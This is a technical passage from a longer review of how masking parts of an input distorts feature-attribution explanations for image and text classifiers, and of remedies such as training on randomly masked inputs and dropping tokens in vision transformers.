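LIME is not the only method affected. Jain and colleagues also tried learned masks, a method from Fong and Vedaldi (2017) that searches directly for a small region whose removal lowers the class score. It assigns each patch a visibility $m_i$ between 0 and 1, blends the picture with black accordingly, and adjusts the visibilities to minimise

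$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert m \rVert_{TV}^{\beta} + f_c(\text{blended picture})$$

The first term penalises hiding a lot of the image, the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring patches, and the third is the model's output for the class. On the ResNet-50, the resulting explanations were also indistinguishable from random in the top-k ablation test. Another weakness of this kind of search is that it minimises the class output on the masked image, so a black shape that pushes the network toward another class is as good a solution as a region that contains the evidence.

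The top-k ablation test does not show that these explanations are worthless, because if hiding any 20 patches makes a ResNet-50 predict "maze", even a perfect ranking will look no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues interpret their result to mean that the bias during evaluation affects the predictions more than the importance of the removed patches does. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the explanations, because it does not rely on the ablation test.

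Once the ResNet-50 was trained on pictures with half the patches removed, its own explanation became the best of the four. But the new network both produced the explanation and was used to test it. Either the explanation or the test could have improved, so we can't tell from this result which fault mattered more in the original network.

Keeping the explanations fixed and changing only the fill isolates the test more cleanly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) did this for networks that classify defects on wafer maps, which are grids that record the state of each chip on a silicon disc. The explanations came from attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, neither of which masks the input. The test removes the highest-ranked parts step by step and measures the area under the model's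 confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Network and explanation | Removed parts set to zero | Removed parts blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention module, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The ViT-Tiny has by far the best score when the fill is zeros, but with blur it drops to third place and the ResNet18 comes first. Zero is the better stand-in here because it is the ordinary background value of a wafer map, which is why the paper chose it, while blurring leaves some of the removed content in place. Still, a reader who saw only the zero column would reach a different conclusion about which explanation to trust than one who saw only the blur column.

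A removal test can also favour a bad explanation. In the four-patch example with the black rectangle, the distorted ranking is 1, 3, 4, 2. Hiding its top three patches lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.16, whereas hiding the correct top three (patches 1 and 2 and either of the others) lowers it only to 0.30. The distorted ranking scores better because the test uses the same masks as the explanation, and therefore has the same artefact. The ranking correctly describes how this model responds to black squares, but not which patches contain the evidence for the class.

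This matters for text classifiers, where removal tests often do distinguish explanations from random rankings. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) replaced words with an "unknown" token in order of importance until the prediction changed. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, this took 10% of the words when KernelSHAP ranked them and 58% when the order was random. The gap was much smaller on short financial headlines, at 60% against 72%. Unlike the test on the ResNet-50, this one clearly distinguishes an explanation from a random order. But KernelSHAP also scores words by hiding them, so part of its advantage over gradient methods may come from finding words whose replacement happens to disturb the model.

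Zafar and colleagues ran the same test on classifiers whose final layers had random, untrained weights, and explanations again beat random lists. They take this as a warning about the test, which seems only partly right, because such a classifier still depends more on some words than on others, and a good explanation should find those words. The result does show that a good score on a removal test is not evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

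Ideally we would test explanations on a model whose deciding feature is known. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, discuss studies that plant such a feature in the training data. But the quality of an explanation method varies with the model and the task, so success on the planted feature may not carry over to the model of interest. They train their own classifier on masked text and claim that this makes explanations better. They do not compare it with an ordinarily trained classifier because they consider the removal test invalid for such a model, which makes it hard to find out how bad that model's explanations were.

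### The seed and the response to a MASK token

Hase and colleagues have a different objection to masked scores. They argue that the drop in confidence doesn't mean what readers think it means. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a decision. But training doesn't teach the model how to respond to out-of-distribution inputs, so its response to them depends heavily on the random seed and on what Hase and colleagues call the model prior, the tendencies that the designer's choices build in before the model sees any data. Both then affect the score.

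Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its prediction for a word, we replace the word with MASK. The input contains nothing else, so every explanation depends on $f(\text{MASK})$, the classifier's output for an input that never appeared in training. Suppose two such classifiers differ only in their random seeds and agree on every word in the dictionary, including "superb", which both give a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first gives MASK a probability of 0.50, the importance score of "superb" is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. If the second gives MASK 0.90, the score is only 0.05.

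This is the count-only artefact with $d = 1$. Within one model, $f(\text{MASK})$ shifts every word's score by the same amount, so "superb" still scores above "decent" if the model is more confident about "superb". However, the size and sign of each score, which are what a reader sees in a single explanation, are arbitrary.

The example may exaggerate how arbitrary the response is, because BERT's original training included MASK tokens and the sentiment data can affect $f(\text{MASK})$ indirectly, for instance by making one class more likely overall. There is evidence that these influences are not enough to make the response sensible. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 classification datasets and tested it on texts in which every token was MASK. Only the length of the text remains, so a sensible model would do at least as well as always guessing the most common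 class. The models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, a separate statistical check found less sign that the masked texts were unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the training set was small enough for the model to retain some of what it had originally learned about the MASK token.

Input length also matters. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a language model's output on inputs made entirely of MASK tokens, looking for a reference input with an output near zero. The output was 1.36 for one token, 0.48 for ten and 0.05 for 25. A single MASK was far from neutral for this model, and the one-word classifier is an extreme case. A long text of only MASK tokens may be a reasonable reference, but LIME and SHAP mostly use partly masked texts, which these figures do not cover.

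Hase and colleagues did not directly measure how much the seed affects explanations. They trained ten models with different seeds on each dataset, but pooled them when computing averages and confidence intervals, and do not report whether the models gave similar explanations for the same text. Their indirect evidence is that sufficiency and comprehensiveness often change considerably when the model trains on masked inputs. This shows that unfamiliarity with masks affects the scores, but not that the seed does. The first step of their argument, a claim about what a typical reader expects, is also untested because they did not survey readers.

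Zafar and colleagues measured the seed's influence. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random initial weights of the layers on top of a pretrained language model. On texts where both made the same prediction, they compared the 25% of words that each explanation ranked highest. The averages below cover four language models and four datasets. Random rankings would overlap by about 14%.

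| Method | Overlap between two seeds | Overlap between trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

KernelSHAP's overlap between seeds ranged from 50% to 75%. Plain gradients, which mask nothing, overlapped by only 68%, so unfamiliar masked inputs cannot be the only reason the seed matters. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also contribute, because a favourable review may contain several words of praise and two models can rely on different ones. They also list out-of-distribution inputs as a possible cause, but do not separate the two.

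The right-hand column shows that training the classifier changed KernelSHAP's scores far more than those of the gradient methods. This counts against a strong version of the misalignment argument, because scores that mostly reflected an untrained response to masks should have changed little. RoBERTa on IMDB is an exception, with 85% overlap between the trained and untrained classifiers. However, the test leaves the pretrained language model intact, so it cannot detect tendencies that model already had.

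Other measurements of the seed's effect vary. *More Than Words* (2021) applied SHAP to whole sentences instead of words. For BERT on IMDB, the top quarter of sentences was identical between two seeds in 53% of cases. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that random initialisation had a limited effect on relevance scores, though the effect was larger for long sentences than for short ones.

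The most extensive experiments use an explanation method that does not mask words. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model per task, an approach that *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) had already applied to a French model. They kept only copies with statistically indistinguishable accuracy. They explained the copies' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the words. To measure stability, they correlated each copy's explanation with the average explanation of the others.

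In one task, Loncour and colleagues compared models that had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical sentences containing "James". All the models were perfectly accurate, and their explanations agreed almost completely. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Accuracy stayed perfect, but the correlation between the models' explanations for that class fell to about 0.7. No word in those sentences is evidence in itself, and the random seed had more influence on how the importance scores were distributed.

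That fits the mechanism Hase and colleagues propose, in which the seed affects a model's behaviour most where the training data constrain it least, although no masks were involved. It also shows why the seed's influence is not always a fault. Two models with different seeds may have learned to rely on different words, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The argument depends on a narrower claim, that masks make explanations differ more between seeds than the models' behaviour on ordinary inputs does. One could test this by training models from several seeds, with and without masked inputs, and comparing how well the explanations agree in each group. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Zafar and colleagues made that comparison.

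## Training the classifier on randomly masked inputs

If masked inputs distort predictions because the classifier never saw any in training, an obvious remedy is to put some into the training data. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training, because a masked copy shows what the input would have been without some of its parts. For a text classifier, each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of texts $x$ with their labels $y$.
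2. For each text, pick a share of words to keep at random from 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.
3. Choose that share of the words at random and remove the others, for example by replacing them with MASK.
4. Add the masked copy to the batch with the same label $y$, which doubles the size of the batch.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the average of $-\ln f_y$, the usual cross-entropy loss, over originals and copies alike.

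The architecture stays the same, and the finished classifier accepts ordinary texts as before.

After training, the classifier will be given inputs masked by explanation methods, so ideally it would be trained on such masks too. But a method like LIME can need hundreds or thousands of model calls to explain a single text, so explaining every training text could multiply the number of calls by up to 1,000. Hase and colleagues reduced the computation by using real explanations only in the last pass through the data. This still took a lot of computation, and the explanations could change with every weight update, so the training data kept shifting. The resulting classifiers sometimes had about the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness as ordinary ones, which suggests that they were less robust to masks than classifiers trained on random masks.

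Another advantage of random masks is that their positions carry no information about the label. If an explanation method tends to keep the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones, a classifier trained on its masks could predict the label from the positions of the MASK tokens and ignore the words.

### What the objective aims at

Let $q_c(x_S)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$ when only the parts in $S$ are visible, and let the choice of $S$ be independent of the text and its label. The loss on the masked copies is

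$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\ln q_y(x_S)\bigr]$$

Now group together all masked copies that look the same. They have the same visible words in the same places, but they come from different texts, so their labels can differ. If $p(c \mid x_S)$ is the share of the group with label $c$, the group's average loss is

$$-\sum_c p(c \mid x_S)\ln q_c(x_S) = H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_S)\bigr) + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_S)\bigr)$$

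The entropy $H$ does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the probability of each label given the visible parts. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), Vafa, Blei and colleagues train language models with the same kind of objective and credit this result to Neil Jethani and co-authors.

For example, suppose 60% of the training copies that read "a MASK film" come from positive reviews. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67 on these copies, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.98. The old label kept in step 4 often no longer fits once the decisive word is gone, but the model learns how uncertain to be from the mixture of labels within the group.

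The ideal result has no missingness bias, because $p(c \mid x_S)$ equals the average prediction, over all plausible completions, of a model whose probabilities on whole texts are accurate. It also does not depend on the random seed. In the earlier example of two one-word sentiment classifiers, "superb" scored 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other. If both had learned from masked copies, and 55% of the words in the dictionary were positive, both would give MASK about 0.55 and "superb" would score 0.40 in each. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that real networks reach this ideal.

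### Where training falls short of the ideal

The distribution of masks used in training matters a great deal in practice, because a network with limited capacity and data cannot match $p(c \mid x_S)$ for every mask. It will trade errors on some masks against errors on others, and masks that are common in training count for more. In theory, any distribution that gives every set of parts a nonzero probability gives the training loss the same minimiser.

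Vafa and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-2, a language model that reads up to 1,024 tokens. If every subset of 1,024 tokens is equally likely, 99% of them contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the chance of getting fewer than ten is below $10^{-284}$. The model would almost never train on short contexts, which are the ones a concise explanation uses. They therefore gave the model the full context half the time. The other half, they drew the number of visible tokens uniformly and then chose which ones to show.

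Hase and colleagues trained their classifiers on texts that were either complete or at most half visible, but comprehensiveness also uses texts with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words in place. The classifiers have to interpolate for these texts, which is probably easier than extrapolating to nearly empty ones, though the experiments do not check this separately.

The shape of a mask can be as unfamiliar to the classifier as its size. Suppose each of the 196 patches in a training picture independently has an even chance of being black. A given block of 4 × 4 patches is then completely black in one picture out of 65,536. There are 121 places for such a block, so at most about one picture in 540 contains one, and roughly half of the remaining patches in that picture are also black. In contrast, an explanation that marks a dog's head produces a mask with one solid black block and leaves the rest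 of the picture intact.

In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) provide some evidence that the shape of the masks used in training matters. One of their networks was trained with random erasing, an existing technique that covers a random rectangle in a training picture. When they then masked individual pixels, starting with the least important, the raw score of the class fell immediately and rapidly, as it did for a network without that training. Training with rectangles evidently did not prepare the network for scattered pixels. Training with one mask colour can also fail to prepare a network for another, as with the networks that handled grey squares but not black ones.

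The derivation also assumes that the model can tell when something is missing. It can if removed words are replaced with MASK tokens, but not always if they are deleted. If we delete "not" from "not good", the copy reads "good" but keeps the label "negative". An ordinary text that reads "good" is labeled "positive", so the classifier gets contradictory labels for the same input and its prediction for the ordinary text gets worse. Black pixels cause the same problem where black is a normal value, as in the background of a brain scan. The effect is probably small for long texts, since few of their shortened versions would pass for complete texts.

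### Text classifiers with missing words

Hase and colleagues used accuracy on partly removed texts to judge how unfamiliar those texts are to a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on two tasks. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways:

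- replacing them with MASK;
- attention masking, which keeps the removed tokens in the sequence but bars every other token from attending to them;
- deleting them, so that the text becomes shorter;
- setting their numerical representations to zero;
- filling the gaps with words that a language model considers plausible, and averaging the predictions over ten such fillings.

MASK and attention masking hurt the performance of ordinary classifiers the least. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with MASK. Filling in plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising because averaging over plausible completions comes closest to the benchmark.

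However, the comparison was not quite even. Filling in words was so slow that Hase and colleagues used only one mask per text for that method. For the other four methods, they drew ten random masks per text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. With 80% of the words removed, about 89% of the words are visible under at least one of ten masks. Some of the deficit from filling in words may therefore come from using a single mask.

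They then applied counterfactual training to BERT on SNLI, again with ten seeds, for every removal method except the slow one. Accuracy on partly removed texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the methods almost disappeared. A significant gap of 2.23 points remained between attention masking and zeros when 80% of the words were removed. Each classifier was trained and tested with the same removal method, so the result does not show that training with one method helps with another. It also covers only one model and one task.

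Higher accuracy shows that the most probable class is right more often, but not that the probabilities are right. Vafa and colleagues checked the probabilities in an artificial language where the correct answer is known. Each sequence has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit occurred more often. If a model sees only one of the 17 digits and it is a 1, then 1 wins whenever at least 8 of the 16 hidden digits are also 1. The correct probability is

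$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{17}}\binom{16}{8} \approx 0.60$$

They trained one small transformer in the ordinary way and another with word dropout, their name for hiding random words during training. The two did equally well on complete sequences. When only a few digits were visible, the ordinary transformer was far too confident, but the one trained with word dropout gave roughly correct probabilities. So a network can come close to the theoretical minimum when sequences are short and training data is plentiful.

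### Why explanations scored worse after training

The explanations that Hase and colleagues computed often looked worse after counterfactual training. The table shows this for random search, an explanation method that tries about 1,000 random sets of words for each text and keeps the set with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Each cell gives the score for the ordinary BERT classifier, then the score for the counterfactually trained one, both in percentage points of confidence.

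| Dataset | Accuracy on whole texts | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 74.16 → 73.76 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 58.81 → 57.35 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.81 → 26.48 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 89.66 → 89.72 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.47 → 18.84 |
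| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96 → 67.76 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.29 → 22.19 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.11 → 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets, including by 24 points on BoolQ. Sufficiency became much worse on SNLI but changed by at most a few points on the other datasets, improving slightly on BoolQ.

Hase and colleagues consider the lower scores a correction. An ordinary classifier responds erratically to heavily masked texts, so among 1,000 attempts, one will usually push its confidence close to 1 or 0 by chance. Random search finds that attempt and returns it as an excellent explanation. Training makes the responses less erratic, so fewer attempts reach these extremes by chance. They think it would be a mistake to prefer the ordinary classifier for being "more easily explained".

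The SNLI result makes this plausible. A typical example has about 24 words, so keeping 5% leaves two words from a pair of sentences, and keeping 10% leaves three. Two or three words rarely settle whether one sentence follows from another. Yet random search found sets that left the ordinary classifier slightly more confident, averaged over the four lengths, than it was with the whole text. A drop of 15 points seems more sensible. (A negative score is not proof of an error in itself, since removing words that count against the predicted class should raise confidence.)

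Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because a classifier trained on incomplete texts learns to use redundant clues, such as the second and third words of praise in a favourable review. Removing some of the words then lowers its confidence less, and the lower score correctly reflects that the classifier relies on more of the text. The table does not distinguish this cause from the loss of lucky accidents.

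Integrated gradients offers a partial check because it adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, here a row of MASK tokens, to the actual text, rather than searching for masks with extreme outputs. Its sufficiency improved after counterfactual training on all five datasets for which Hase and colleagues report it, for example from 43.76 to 32.91 on SNLI and from 20.78 to 9.05 on BoolQ. So training did not make explanations worse for every method, and the scores that worsened most came from methods that could benefit from erratic outputs. Still, a classifier that handles missing words well will keep more of its confidence under almost any mask, so the improvement does not show that integrated gradients now selects better words.

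### Image classifiers

Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with the same settings as before, except that they blacked out a random half of the patches in each picture during training. As they removed more patches from the test pictures, the new network kept its predictions much longer than the original. Stable predictions don't show that a network is accurate, since a network that ignored its input would also never change its predictions. But Hooker and colleagues found that networks trained on masked pictures can also be accurate on them, even with 90% of the pixels removed.

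The top-k ablation test distinguished LIME explanations from random lists on this network, but not on the original. The LIME explanations for this network also looked more natural, with more of the highlighted patches on the object and fewer in the background. Jain and colleagues add that looking natural doesn't guarantee that an explanation is good, because a network may really rely on the background.

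Brocki and Chung test explanations that do not involve masks, which narrows down the possible reasons for such an improvement. For ImageNet and Food-101, they draw a rate of up to 30% in half of the training batches and set each pixel to zero with that probability. They occasionally also zero a square up to 10 pixels wide. They then compute gradient-based explanations and remove pixels from the test images twice, starting once with the most important and once with the least important. A good ranking should make the class score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they use the area between the two curves to measure the ranking's quality. The table gives this area for a ResNet-50 on Food-101.

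| Explanation | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Random ranking | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Signed explanations, which distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it, gained the most from training with masks. The ranking of the methods also changed completely. On the ordinary network, squared SmoothGrad was the best method and signed integrated gradients were among the worst. On the network trained with masks, signed integrated gradients did more than twice as well as squared SmoothGrad.

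When Brocki and Chung removed the pixels with the most negative scores first, the class score should have risen, because those pixels supposedly count against the class. It fell immediately on the ordinary network, but on the network trained with masks it rose for as long as the removed pixels had negative scores. They hypothesize that, on the ordinary network, the damage done by the mask hid the benefit of removing contrary evidence.

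Gradients are computed without masking the input, so masks cannot have distorted these explanations directly. The improvement must come from a more reliable test or from a change in the network, whose gradients may have become easier to interpret. Computing the explanations on the ordinary network and testing them on the new one would help separate these two causes, but the two networks might use different evidence.

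### Masked fine-tuning of language models

Madsen and colleagues fine-tune RoBERTa to classify texts with any share of their tokens masked. RoBERTa's original training used the MASK token, but only at rates of roughly 12% to 15%. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a removal rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random, so training also covers texts between half-visible and complete. They also include masked texts in the validation data, which they use to decide when to stop training. They call the result a "faithfulness measurable" model because one can test explanations of it by masking words, without training another model.

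Masked fine-tuning also fixed the failure on texts made entirely of MASK tokens, where the classifiers now did about as well as they would by always guessing the most common class.

The masks chosen by an explanation may be unlike the random masks used in training, so Madsen and colleagues check for this with a statistical test called MaSF. The test first records the network's internal values on the validation texts, which contain random masks. For a new text masked according to an explanation, it calculates how unusual each internal value is compared with that record, then combines the results into a single p-value, correcting for the large number of comparisons. A low p-value means that the network is in a state it rarely or never reached on the validation texts.

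With masked fine-tuning, texts masked according to the various explanations consistently passed the test. The few exceptions, such as one set of artificial reading puzzles, failed only when every word was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, because the validation data contain hardly any completely masked texts and the classifiers' accuracy on those texts was fine. They acknowledge that passing cannot prove an input is familiar, but it is the most direct evidence that training on random masks prepares a text classifier for the masks used in explanations. There is no comparable check for solid black blocks in photographs.

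They then compared explanation methods by masking the top 10% of words, recomputing the explanation, masking another 10%, and so on. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. On SST-2, masking one word at a time and recording the effect scored 51.6, against 31.8 for signed integrated gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. A search that directly optimises the masking order scored 56.4. On the artificial puzzles, masking one word at a time and signed integrated gradients tied at about 40.

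Because this classifier handles masked texts sensibly, artefacts shared with the test explain less of the lead held by the methods that use masks than they might with an ordinary classifier. But the search method still wins partly because it optimises the quantity that the test measures.

Madsen and colleagues leave language models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2, to future work. Vafa and colleagues had already trained such a model to handle missing words, for a different kind of explanation. They explain a predicted word by its rationale, the smallest set of earlier words from which the model still predicts it. Checking every set is impossible, so they start with almost no words and repeatedly add the one that most increases the predicted word's probability, until the predicted word is the most probable.

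Ordinary GPT-2 is badly suited to inputs with missing words. When its only input is the word "the", anywhere but at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. Fine-tuning with word dropout fixed this error.

To test the rationales, Vafa and colleagues wrote short passages in which one word determines the answer. In one, a traveller lands in Japan and later mentions staying in the capital, and the model should continue with "Tokyo". An irrelevant sentence about a bad dream comes in between. They kept only passages where the model made the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence, so a good rationale should not need any of its words. Fine-tuning shortened the average rationale from 13.1 to 7.1 tokens and raised the share of rationales without any irrelevant words from 30% to 43%.

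Training on incomplete inputs made GPT-2's rationales shorter, but BERT on SNLI needed more words to stay confident. The number of possible answers may explain the difference. SNLI has only three classes, so an erratic prediction on a nearly empty text often matches the original one, and a few arbitrary words can look sufficient. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so an erratic prediction almost never matches the original token, and the method has to keep adding words until the text looks normal enough. If this is right, missingness bias can make explanations look too good when there are few possible answers and make them needlessly long when there are many.

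### The cost

The price of all this is usually some accuracy on ordinary inputs, though not always.

| Method | Model | Masking during training | Change on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | BERT | one masked copy of each text, 50–95% removed | −0.7 points on average over six datasets |
| Madsen and colleagues | RoBERTa | half of each batch, 0–100% removed | no loss on average over 16 datasets |
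| Vafa and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | half the time, any number of tokens visible | no loss |
| Brocki and Chung | ResNet-50 | half of the batches, scattered pixels and small squares | −1.5 points on ImageNet, −2.0 on Food-101 |

In the experiments of Hase and colleagues, the average loss was 0.7 points, but results ranged from a gain of 0.06 on FEVER to a loss of 1.46 on Evidence Inference. These figures compare only the best of ten classifiers from each training method, so some of the variation between datasets is probably chance. GPT-2 improved slightly at predicting ordinary text, but Vafa and colleagues think this is because their test texts resembled the fine-tuning data.

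Training seems to require some intact inputs. When Madsen and colleagues trained only on masked texts, performance on complete texts fell and training often failed to converge. Even with half of each batch intact, the larger version of RoBERTa failed in up to three of five runs on two sets of artificial puzzles. Madsen and colleagues suspect that better training settings would prevent this.

Accuracy drops more on photographs than on text, which may be partly due to capacity. Madsen and colleagues believe that language models have enough spare capacity to learn the additional task, and the smaller RoBERTa has 125 million weights, about five times as many as a ResNet-50. RoBERTa has also already seen MASK tokens in pretraining. But the settings matter too, and Brocki and Chung used the values chosen for Food-101 on ImageNet without retuning them. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and milder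 masks, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

The extra computation is modest compared with training on real explanations. Counterfactual training doubles each batch. Masked fine-tuning keeps the batch size the same but needs roughly twice as many passes through the data, presumably because only half of the texts are intact in each pass. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, took Vafa and colleagues 15 hours on a single graphics processor. A greater obstacle is that someone has to be able and willing to change the weights. This is easy for a classifier still in development, but one already in use would have to be replaced with a new classifier, which may reach its decisions differently.

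## Networks that can leave inputs out

Vision transformers can leave out parts of an image because self-attention accepts any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed patches from an ordinary vision transformer's input by deleting their tokens, and concluded that such a model doesn't need masked training. Later results only partly support this conclusion. Deleting tokens prevents the mask's colour from affecting the output, but a network may still respond badly when most of its tokens are gone.

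### Deleting a patch

Token dropping works as follows:

1. The model cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. It turns each patch into a token and adds the code for the patch's position.
3. We delete the tokens of the patches we want to remove.
4. The self-attention layers process the remaining tokens, which keep their original position codes.
5. The model computes the class probabilities as usual.

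We have to delete patches after step 2. If we deleted them first and numbered the rest from 1, a patch from the bottom of the picture could get the position code for a patch in the middle.

In a self-attention layer, each token gives every token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

It then updates itself by mixing the tokens' contents in these proportions. Suppose there are three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If we delete the third token, the sum of the exponentials falls from 11.11 to 10.11, and the two remaining weights become 0.731 and 0.269, which are in the same ratio as before.

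Attention masking gives the same result without deleting anything. The third token stays in the sequence, but we replace its score with a very large negative number before the softmax. Its exponential is then practically zero, and the weights are 0.731, 0.269 and 0. We have to repeat this in every layer, because the hidden token still carries the content of its patch and would pass it on in the first layer without a mask. The other operations in a standard vision transformer treat each token separately, so attention is the only route by which the content could spread. (Language models such as GPT-3 use the same device to keep each word from attending to later ones.)

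The choice between deletion and attention masking is mostly practical. Deletion saves computation because, with half the patches gone, each layer compares only a quarter as many pairs of tokens. Attention masking makes it easier to process images together when they have different numbers of visible patches. Jain and colleagues combine the two by deleting tokens, padding the shorter sequences with dummy tokens, and masking the dummies.

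Masking after the softmax doesn't work as well. Setting the third weight to zero at that point leaves 0.665, 0.245 and 0, which add up to only 0.910. The hidden patch also still affects the other two weights, because its score is part of the denominator. If its score were 2 instead of 0, those weights would be 0.422 and 0.155.

A black patch, in contrast, gets a token like any other patch. It receives attention even if its score is 0, because $e^0 = 1$. In the example, it would receive 9% of the weight. If half of the 196 patches were black with a score of 0 and the other half had a score of 1, the black patches would together receive 27% of the weight.

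Dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to the colour of the mask by construction, but not necessarily to its shape, although Balasubramanian and Feizi write that it makes the model completely insensitive to both. The position codes of the remaining tokens still show where the gaps are, so a network could in principle recognise a gap shaped like a pair of sunglasses, though only at the coarse resolution of the patches.

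### Patches cut by the edge of a mask

The outline of an object rarely follows the grid of patches. Jain and colleagues drop a patch's whole token when any part of the patch should be removed. They describe the removed region as slightly larger than intended, but it can be much larger when the intended region is small or isolated. For example, a 28 × 28 pixel square that starts 28 pixels from the top and left edges of the picture touches three rows and three columns of patches, so removing it deletes 48 × 48 pixels, almost three times its area. The excess is relatively smaller when neighbouring squares are also removed, because they share the deleted tokens.

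Dropping every patch that a hidden region touches puts the transformer at a disadvantage in comparisons with a convolutional network, because the transformer loses more of the picture. It can also cause errors in explanations. For example, to find out whether a classifier recognises a person's sunglasses from the nose and ears, we want to hide only the glasses, but dropping every patch they touch also removes some of the face.

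### An ordinary transformer with missing patches

Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The models are similar in size, with 26 million and 22 million weights. Both were trained with the same plain augmentation, which did not include masked pictures. The researchers blacked out patches for the ResNet-50 and dropped the same patches' tokens for ViT-S.

The ResNet-50 misclassified all three masked versions of the flatworm image, but ViT-S still labeled two of them "flatworm". It labeled the third "sea slug", which is a reasonable mistake. Across all the images, the class entropy of ViT-S stayed high regardless of the order in which patches were removed. With a random half of the patches gone, its predictions were still spread almost evenly over the classes.

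A model that guessed at random would also have high entropy, so high entropy alone would not be reassuring. But ViT-S also kept its original prediction for most pictures even when large parts were missing, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one in WordNet. A smaller pair of networks, ViT-T and ResNet-18, gave similar results.

LIME explanations also improved. Token dropping requires no mask colour, so the explanations can't vary with that choice, though their patch rankings may still be wrong. The top-k ablation test is more informative. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest when the patches ranked highest by its own explanation were removed, and next fastest when the ranking came from a second ViT-S trained with a different seed. Removing the patches ranked highest for the ResNet-50, or patches from a random list, changed few predictions. On the ResNet-50,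 all four kinds of list had done about equally well.

The test works on ViT-S because removing random patches does so little damage that a good ranking can be distinguished from a random one. However, an artefact of dropping tokens could still benefit both the explanation and the test. When Jain and colleagues removed superpixels instead of patches, random removal did more damage to ViT-S, which they attribute to the superpixels' larger average size.

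Some of the improvement comes from the transformer itself, not from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S instead, it did worse than with dropped tokens but still much better than the ResNet-50 on class entropy, changed predictions and similarity in WordNet. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the picture randomly blacked out. Robustness on ImageNet doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere, though. The model that missed a visible tumor in a partly blackened brain scan was also a vision transformer.

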